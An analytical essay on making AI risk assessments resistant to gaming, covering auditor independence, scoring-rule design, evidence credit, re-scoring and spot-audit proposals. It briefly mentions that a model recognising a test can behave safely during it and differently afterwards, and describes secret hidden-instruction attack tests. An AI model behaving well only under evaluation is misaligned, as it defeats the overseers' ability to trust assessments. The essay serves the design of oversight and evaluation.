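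In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of the statewide reports.

### What carries over to AI

Many AI assessments resemble Gujarat's old system. The company under review often picks the assessor, who would like to be hired again, and a bad result brings the company obligations or delays. New York's audits of hiring software are set up the same way.

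| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Can the audited party replace the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | Yes |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool, at a flat rate | No |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed rate | No |
| New York's hiring law | The employer | The employer | Yes, by hiring another |

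Calling an auditor "independent" leaves out the most important facts. The auditors in the old Gujarat system were certified outsiders who had to rotate, but the plants could still switch to other auditors.

AI assessments also lack several conditions that helped the experiment work. The back-checkers could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, so a large gap between two readings was good evidence of a false report. But two experts grading the harm an AI agent could do may honestly disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about mental-health advice. An accuracy bonus would then pay assessors to guess what the second assessor will write. The bonus would work better for questions with checkable answers, such as whether an agent can send email outside the company without approval.

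Random assignment also requires enough qualified assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the two regions in the first year. If only two organisations can evaluate the most capable models, choosing between them at random does little to weaken their ties to the developers.

An AI assessor also relies on the developer for access to the model, its tools and its logs, whereas a factory auditor can put a probe in the chimney to measure emissions. OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

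Finally, the regulator acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it disconnected utilities at about 10% of the plants at least once. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which fits the finding that those plants cut their emissions most. If a high AI risk grade has no consequences, more honest grading won't make the system safer.

Under both systems in the experiment, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards. AI assessments have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test can behave safely during it and differently afterwards.

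### Changing the scale

Some gaming depends on how a scale treats particular answers, so its designers can make it harder without changing who does the scoring.

#### Unknown answers score high

Canada could give unknown answers the highest score instead of the lowest, so that departments don't benefit from failing to find out. Suppose a project has 80 risk points from the questions its team can answer, and three unanswered questions worth up to 4 points each. Giving those three the highest score would bring the total to 92. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum, so the added points could move a project just below that threshold into Level III.

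| | If unknown answers score lowest | If unknown answers score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone checks | 80 points (47%), Level II | 92 points (54%), Level III |
| Checks find 4 points of risk | 84 points (49.7%), Level II | 84 points (49.7%), Level II |
| Checks find 10 points of risk | 90 points (53%), Level III | 90 points (53%), Level III |

Reversing the rule gives the team a reason to investigate, because investigating can then only lower the risk score, whereas under the current rule it can only raise the score.

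The rule penalizes teams that can't get the answer, for example because a supplier won't say what data it used for training. Some teams will also write "no" where they would once have written "unknown", which is harder to spot, so a second rule about evidence is needed.

Reporting a range is a milder option. Naik and colleagues' AgentStripes scale gives higher scores to better-built agents. In their worked example, they publish two scores for one agent: 51.25 out of 100 if an unrated feature is left out, and 48.24 if it counts as zero. But the headline score normally leaves out unrated features, so a developer with a weak feature would do better if the judges never saw it. The headline score counts unrated features as zero only when the judges have rated fewer than 70% of the relevant features or the score includes fewer than 20. For features that can limit the final level, Naik and colleagues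 always report the lower result.

#### Credit only for inspected evidence

Scoring rules can also limit credit to safeguards that someone has inspected. Otherwise, the easiest way to claim mitigation credit is to describe a safeguard that doesn't work or doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues list the files that count as evidence for each security control and give a 0 if none of them shows the control.

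Public code provided enough evidence to assess only 15 of the 62 controls in the full framework, because companies keep much of the other evidence in internal records. Under this approach, a company that won't share those records would lose credit for real safeguards. Teams can also see from a published list which files to write. For threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), one of the accepted files is called THREAT_MODEL.md, and a team could produce a plausible one in an afternoon without changing the software.

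Naik and colleagues give partial credit according to the strength of the evidence. Documentation earns 50% of the credit, code usually 70%, the developer's own test runs 85% and tests in the assessor's sandbox 100%. The assessor multiplies this percentage by the feature's rating divided by the maximum of 3. A developer can still gain from a generous description, because a top-rated safeguard supported only by documentation earns 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate safeguard visible in the code, at 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47.

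Naik and colleagues limit gaming by requiring demonstrations for the higher levels. An agent can't get more than two of the seven stripes until test runs show its main safety features working, because a production setting might turn off an approval step that is present in the code. The test for resistance to hidden instructions uses at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen, and the agent has to pass each scenario five times out of five.

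A developer may submit its own runs, but the assessor repeats a random sample of them where possible. If a developer made up 10 of its 100 runs, a random sample of 10 would include at least one invented run about 67% of the time. Nobody has tried this part of the method yet, because the published assessments didn't use test runs.

Saparning proposes withholding all scores until the evidence is complete, which he says prevents metric gaming. He would also store a digital fingerprint of every document to expose later changes. The completeness check would stop a team from skipping documents, but a document that was false from the start would pass both checks.

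#### Gradual adjustments in place of cliffs

Designers can also make each step near a threshold worth less. On Canada's form, a project gets no deduction until it earns its 62nd mitigation point, when it gets the full 15%. If the deduction instead grew steadily from zero to 15% over those 62 points, each one would take only about 0.2 risk points off a project with 90, leaving little reason to fake a consultation.

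But a small change in score could still move a project to a different level. With the sliding deduction, the same project would need only 26 mitigation points to drop below 50% and reach Level II. More projects would get a lower level with weaker safeguards, unless the government also reduced the maximum deduction.

The duties can be gradual too. A bank could check more of an agent's records as its score rises, instead of jumping from 50 to 200 at a tier boundary. An outside review is harder to divide, but the chance of getting one can vary with the score. If that chance rose by two percentage points with each point of risk, a team that shaved six points off its score would lower it by 12 percentage points instead of escaping review altogether. But two identical systems could then get different treatment by luck. A lottery also makes no sense for the most dangerous systems, which should all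 get a review.

#### A published reason for each item

A team can satisfy the wording of a question while defeating its purpose, for example by having someone approve every action without reading it. An assessor who knows the question's purpose can reject that answer. For each feature that can hold an agent at a low level, Naik and colleagues publish the reason for it and an example of the failure it is meant to prevent. They want consequential actions controlled because nobody can undo a mistake in a real action. Their example is an agent that cancels all of a customer's orders when asked to cancel the last one, which unread approvals wouldn't prevent.

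Publishing the reasons for rule changes also makes it harder to redefine a level quietly. Huang and colleagues keep their rules in a signed, numbered file with a log of why each change was made, and every assessment records which version it used. Naik and colleagues disclosed that they changed their rules after seeing the first results, which would otherwise look suspicious. They then found nine more corrections, which they kept out of the reported results. They recalculated the stored ratings using the corrections they could apply, so readers can see what difference those make.

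Writing and defending the reasons takes time and may slow urgent changes. The reasons may also be weak. For example, nine of the 40 features in AgentStripes came from practice guidance and have no recorded source.

None of these four changes stops a team from splitting one system into two that each look harmless. To prevent this, someone outside the team has to decide what counts as the system.

### Changing the scoring

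A second assessor helps most when they don't know the first grade, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Ideally, they also don't know which grade the organisation would prefer, since forensic experts' judgements shifted towards the side they thought had hired them. Hiding that preference is difficult in a small company where everyone knows the launch date, so the second assessor may have to come from outside.

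The direction of many disagreements between assessors can reveal bias, though a single disagreement is little evidence of it. If a team's assessor and a second assessor differ honestly, the team's grade should be the lower one about half the time. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 75 grades, and the team's grade is lower in at least 21 of the 30. That would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The second assessor might just be stricter, so comparing the same two people on systems where nothing depends on the grade would help distinguish strictness from bias.

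Scoring everything twice roughly doubles the work. Random re-scoring takes less. At the 20% rate used in Gujarat, an assessor who graded 15 systems and shaded every grade would have about a 96% chance of at least one re-check, while one who shaded a single important grade would have only a 20% chance of having that grade re-checked. An organisation that worries more about rare, serious cases than about habitual shading should therefore re-score a larger share of the cases near a threshold.

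Reviewers should re-score some systems with low grades as well as high ones. If they re-score only the systems graded High, a team can avoid re-scoring by grading its system Medium. Reviewers should also announce what share of systems they will re-score, but not which ones.

The organisation also needs a rule for settling disagreements between assessors, or the team will argue for whichever grade it prefers. Huang and colleagues had both assessors recheck the files, then gave a control the lower score if it was still ambiguous. Defaulting to the lower score rewards teams for producing clear evidence, but it can make a system look worse than either assessor thought. Across the 15 controls in KServe, one assessor's scores add up to 16 and the other's to 19. If every disagreement had remained ambiguous, the total would have been 13.

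Naik and colleagues use the median of three ratings, which limits the influence of one unusual judge, and mark a feature as contested if the ratings differ by more than a point. Developers can dispute any rating, and the report includes the dispute and the assessor's response. This is fair to developers, but they will rarely dispute a rating for being too favorable. Customers, competitors and the public might dispute such ratings if they had a way to do so.

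### Seven proposed mechanisms

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) suggests seven ways to stop researchers from making only a token effort. The suggestions are meant for safety research, such as a paper claiming that a method makes a model less deceptive, but most could also apply to risk scores.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
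| Random spot-audits | Journals and funders check a sample of accepted work against the files it promised | Claiming evidence that doesn't exist |
| Verification by lottery | Outsiders try to reproduce or break a random share of the important safety claims | Steering checkers towards easy claims |
| Signed releases | Authors publish fingerprints of their key files | Changing evidence after the fact |
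| Public corrections | Anyone can report an error, and the reply stays on record | Ignoring known mistakes |
| Logged exceptions | A public log shows what authors withhold, why, and when someone will reconsider | Using secrecy as an excuse |
| Minimum fields for attack tests | Reports must include the threat, the limits on the attackers and the definition of success | Passing off a weak test as a strong one |
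| Disclosure of special access | Authors list models, computing power or tools that outsiders can't get | Presenting a result as easier to check than it is |

Navaie has tested none of the seven. The paper does test a related checklist for grading research by applying it to eight influential papers. The author team did all the scoring, and a second member scored three of the papers, which gave 24 pairs of grades with 83% agreement and a weighted kappa of 0.79. Those figures suggest that two people can apply the checklist in a similar way, but they aren't evidence that spot-audits or lotteries reduce gaming. Navaie describes the code as a proposal and plans a controlled trial as the last of four stages.

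The Gujarat experiment comes closest to testing the first two, because random back-checks were part of a package that worked, but that package also included random assignment, a flat fee and eventually a bonus. Navaie proposes that journals and funders publish only the overall results of spot-audits, which would show how common false claims are but not who made them.

Spot audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If a false claim saves a company $200,000 and auditors check 5% of claims, the penalty has to exceed $4 million before cheating stops paying on average, even if every check catches the problem. If auditors check 20% of claims, the penalty has to exceed only $1 million.

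Navaie sorts claims into four tiers by how much depends on them and uses a lottery to choose which to check, but only the top two tiers enter it. A laboratory can therefore avoid the lottery by labelling a strong claim as ordinary research, although Navaie says the lottery prevents this. Giving lower-tier claims a small chance of being drawn would close this gap with little extra checking.

Logged exceptions look especially useful for laws like New York's, where a missing audit isn't necessarily a violation. If employers had to log why they decided the law doesn't cover each piece of software, a regulator could review a sample of those decisions. The regulator would still miss employers that had never heard of the law, since they would have logged nothing.

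Navaie also reports a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even then, most would cite no outside check.

### Capture, cost and secrecy

Companies can capture outside assessors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The experiment shows that this isn't inevitable, but random assignment gives power to whoever runs the draw and sets the fee. Officials can have favourites too, which is a good reason to let software make the draw. Someone also has to keep checking the assessors, because a company that can't choose its assessor can still offer them a job later.

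Poor access is harder to fix. A rule can give assessors the right to run a model and read its logs, but the developer may be the only one who knows which logs exist. Navaie's proposal allows researchers to share sensitive material with approved outsiders without publishing it, but requires a committee with named members to approve each restriction. For the most consequential claims, the committee must be a formal body that has standing members and keeps minutes. An assessor who gets less access than they need can at least say so next to the grade, so that readers don't assume the assessor checked everything and found no problem.

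Stricter evidence rules also favour large firms. A $50,000 assessment is 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million, but 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion. A large firm can also afford to produce convincing but empty paperwork, a risk that Navaie acknowledges. Lighter rules for low-stakes work help small firms, but they give everyone a reason to describe their work as low-stakes.

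Shared funding avoids that problem. The plants in Gujarat were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of capital investment, and the central pool paid about $900 per audit. The researchers raised that money for the study, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy that rises with revenue. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets for teams trying to refute prominent claims.

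Keeping the criteria secret stops teams from designing a system around them, but it stops applicants from explaining why a refusal was wrong and journalists from noticing that two similar systems got different grades. Officials could also change the criteria for a favoured company without anyone finding out.

An assessor can get most of the benefit of secrecy by hiding which cases it will check, even if it publishes the criteria. In Gujarat, the pollution limits and the 20% rate were public, and only the choice of plants was secret. Naik and colleagues likewise publish the pass mark for hidden-instruction attacks but keep the attacks themselves from the developer. These attacks lose their value once a developer has trained against them, so the assessor has to keep finding new ones. After each round, the assessor can publish the old attacks so that outsiders can check whether the test was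 fair.
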